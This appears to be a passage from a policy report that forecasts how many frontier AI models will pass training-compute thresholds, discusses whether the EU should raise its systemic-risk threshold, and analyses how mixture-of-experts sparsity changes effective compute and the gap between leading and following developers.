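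Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass such thresholds. They projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about 4.1x a year, assigned 30–40% of it to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes following the pattern of 2017–2023. The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of these models by the end of each year, with 90% intervals for 2028.

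| Threshold | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 77 | 117 | 165 (103–306) |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 24 | 47 | 81 (45–148) |
| $10^{27}$ FLOP | 2 | 10 | 27 (9–56) |

The $10^{26}$ row matches a threshold in the US AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration moved to withdraw that May. Epoch's projection, made a month after Kumar and Manning's, is somewhat higher, at about 30 models above $10^{26}$ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Neither forecast is a count of regulated models. For example, some of the models will never be on sale in the EU, and companies that modify someone else's model may also have obligations.

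Neither forecast accounts for sparsity. Its effect on these counts is probably small, because the counts depend on how much compute developers can afford, and developers tend to use any savings to train better models. Lower utilization would reduce the counts somewhat. If it halved the compute of every run, interpolating between the rows of the table gives about 58 models above $10^{26}$ FLOP by the end of 2028 instead of 81.

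The number of capable models changes much more. If every model had a multiplier of 6, a training run of $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would match a dense run of $10^{26}$ FLOP. The same interpolation gives about 140 models trained with at least $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028, so a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP would miss around 60 of them.

Sparsity also complicates counts of today's models. In a list from about mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP, but it inferred the compute of several closed models from their benchmark scores. Such estimates are closer to effective compute than to training compute. When Epoch tested the method on DeepSeek-V2, which has a sparsity ratio of 11, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure. Sparsity may not be the only reason, since the method also overestimated the compute of Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model, by a factor of 1.9. The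 list includes Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google describes as an MoE model, at an inferred $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If that estimate is too high by the same factor as the one for DeepSeek-V2, the model's true compute is well below the threshold.

EU governments have mostly discussed raising the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission can change it on its own through a delegated act, and that France and Germany pushed for a higher one to reduce the burden on their companies. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's plans for the year. But the Commission still hadn't committed to a change in April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

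Raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ FLOP would roughly halve the number of models covered by the end of 2028. It would also exempt sparse models as good as a dense model trained with up to $6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The case for raising it is therefore stronger if the aim is to follow the frontier than if it is to cover every model above a fixed level of ability.

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier. If it covered every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, it would capture a median of 14–16 models each year through 2028. Sparsity affects this comparison only if developers use it to different degrees, for example if smaller developers build sparser models than the leaders. A model trained with a twelfth of the leader's compute would fall below the threshold, even if greater sparsity gave it twice the leader's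 compute multiplier and therefore a sixth of the leader's effective compute.

### Developers with less compute

The same arithmetic suggests that sparsity helps smaller developers keep up. The best-documented sparse models come from companies, many of them Chinese, with less compute than the American leaders. If a leader uses a ratio of 8 and a follower uses 30, the follower's multiplier is about twice as high. With compute growing 3.55x a year, that makes up for about half a year of growth.

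The leaders can copy this, and probably have to some extent, since even GPT-4 was reportedly an MoE model. Once both sides use the same ratio, a tenfold gap in training compute is again a tenfold gap in effective compute. If the multiplier grows by a factor of 1.26 with each tenfold increase in compute, the gap becomes 12.6-fold. The follower still lags by 1.8 years, because effective compute also grows faster for both.

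The data shortage helps the follower. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs only about a third as much text for the same design, so it can benefit fully from sparsity while the leader has to repeat data. But a small company may not have enough simultaneous users to run a sparse model cheaply, and slow links between chips, like those on DeepSeek's H800s, are also a disadvantage.

Sparsity can't explain most of why the followers are so close behind. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. Grok 4 took about 50 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining, and at 3.55x a year that gap corresponds to three years. Even if the leader's model were dense, a multiplier of 6 from sparsity would reduce those three years only to 1.7. The comparison is rough, because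 the top open model in Epoch's test was GLM-5.3 and cyber skills are only one kind of ability. Better data, further training after pretraining, and learning from the outputs of stronger models probably account for much of the rest.

Followers also face leaders whose compute is growing faster than theirs. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled. At those rates, the ratio of OpenAI's compute to that of a developer growing as fast as the total would rise by a third each year, offsetting a twofold advantage from sparser models in about two and a half years. Higher rental prices would offset it sooner, since a 30% increase means a fixed budget buys 23% less compute.
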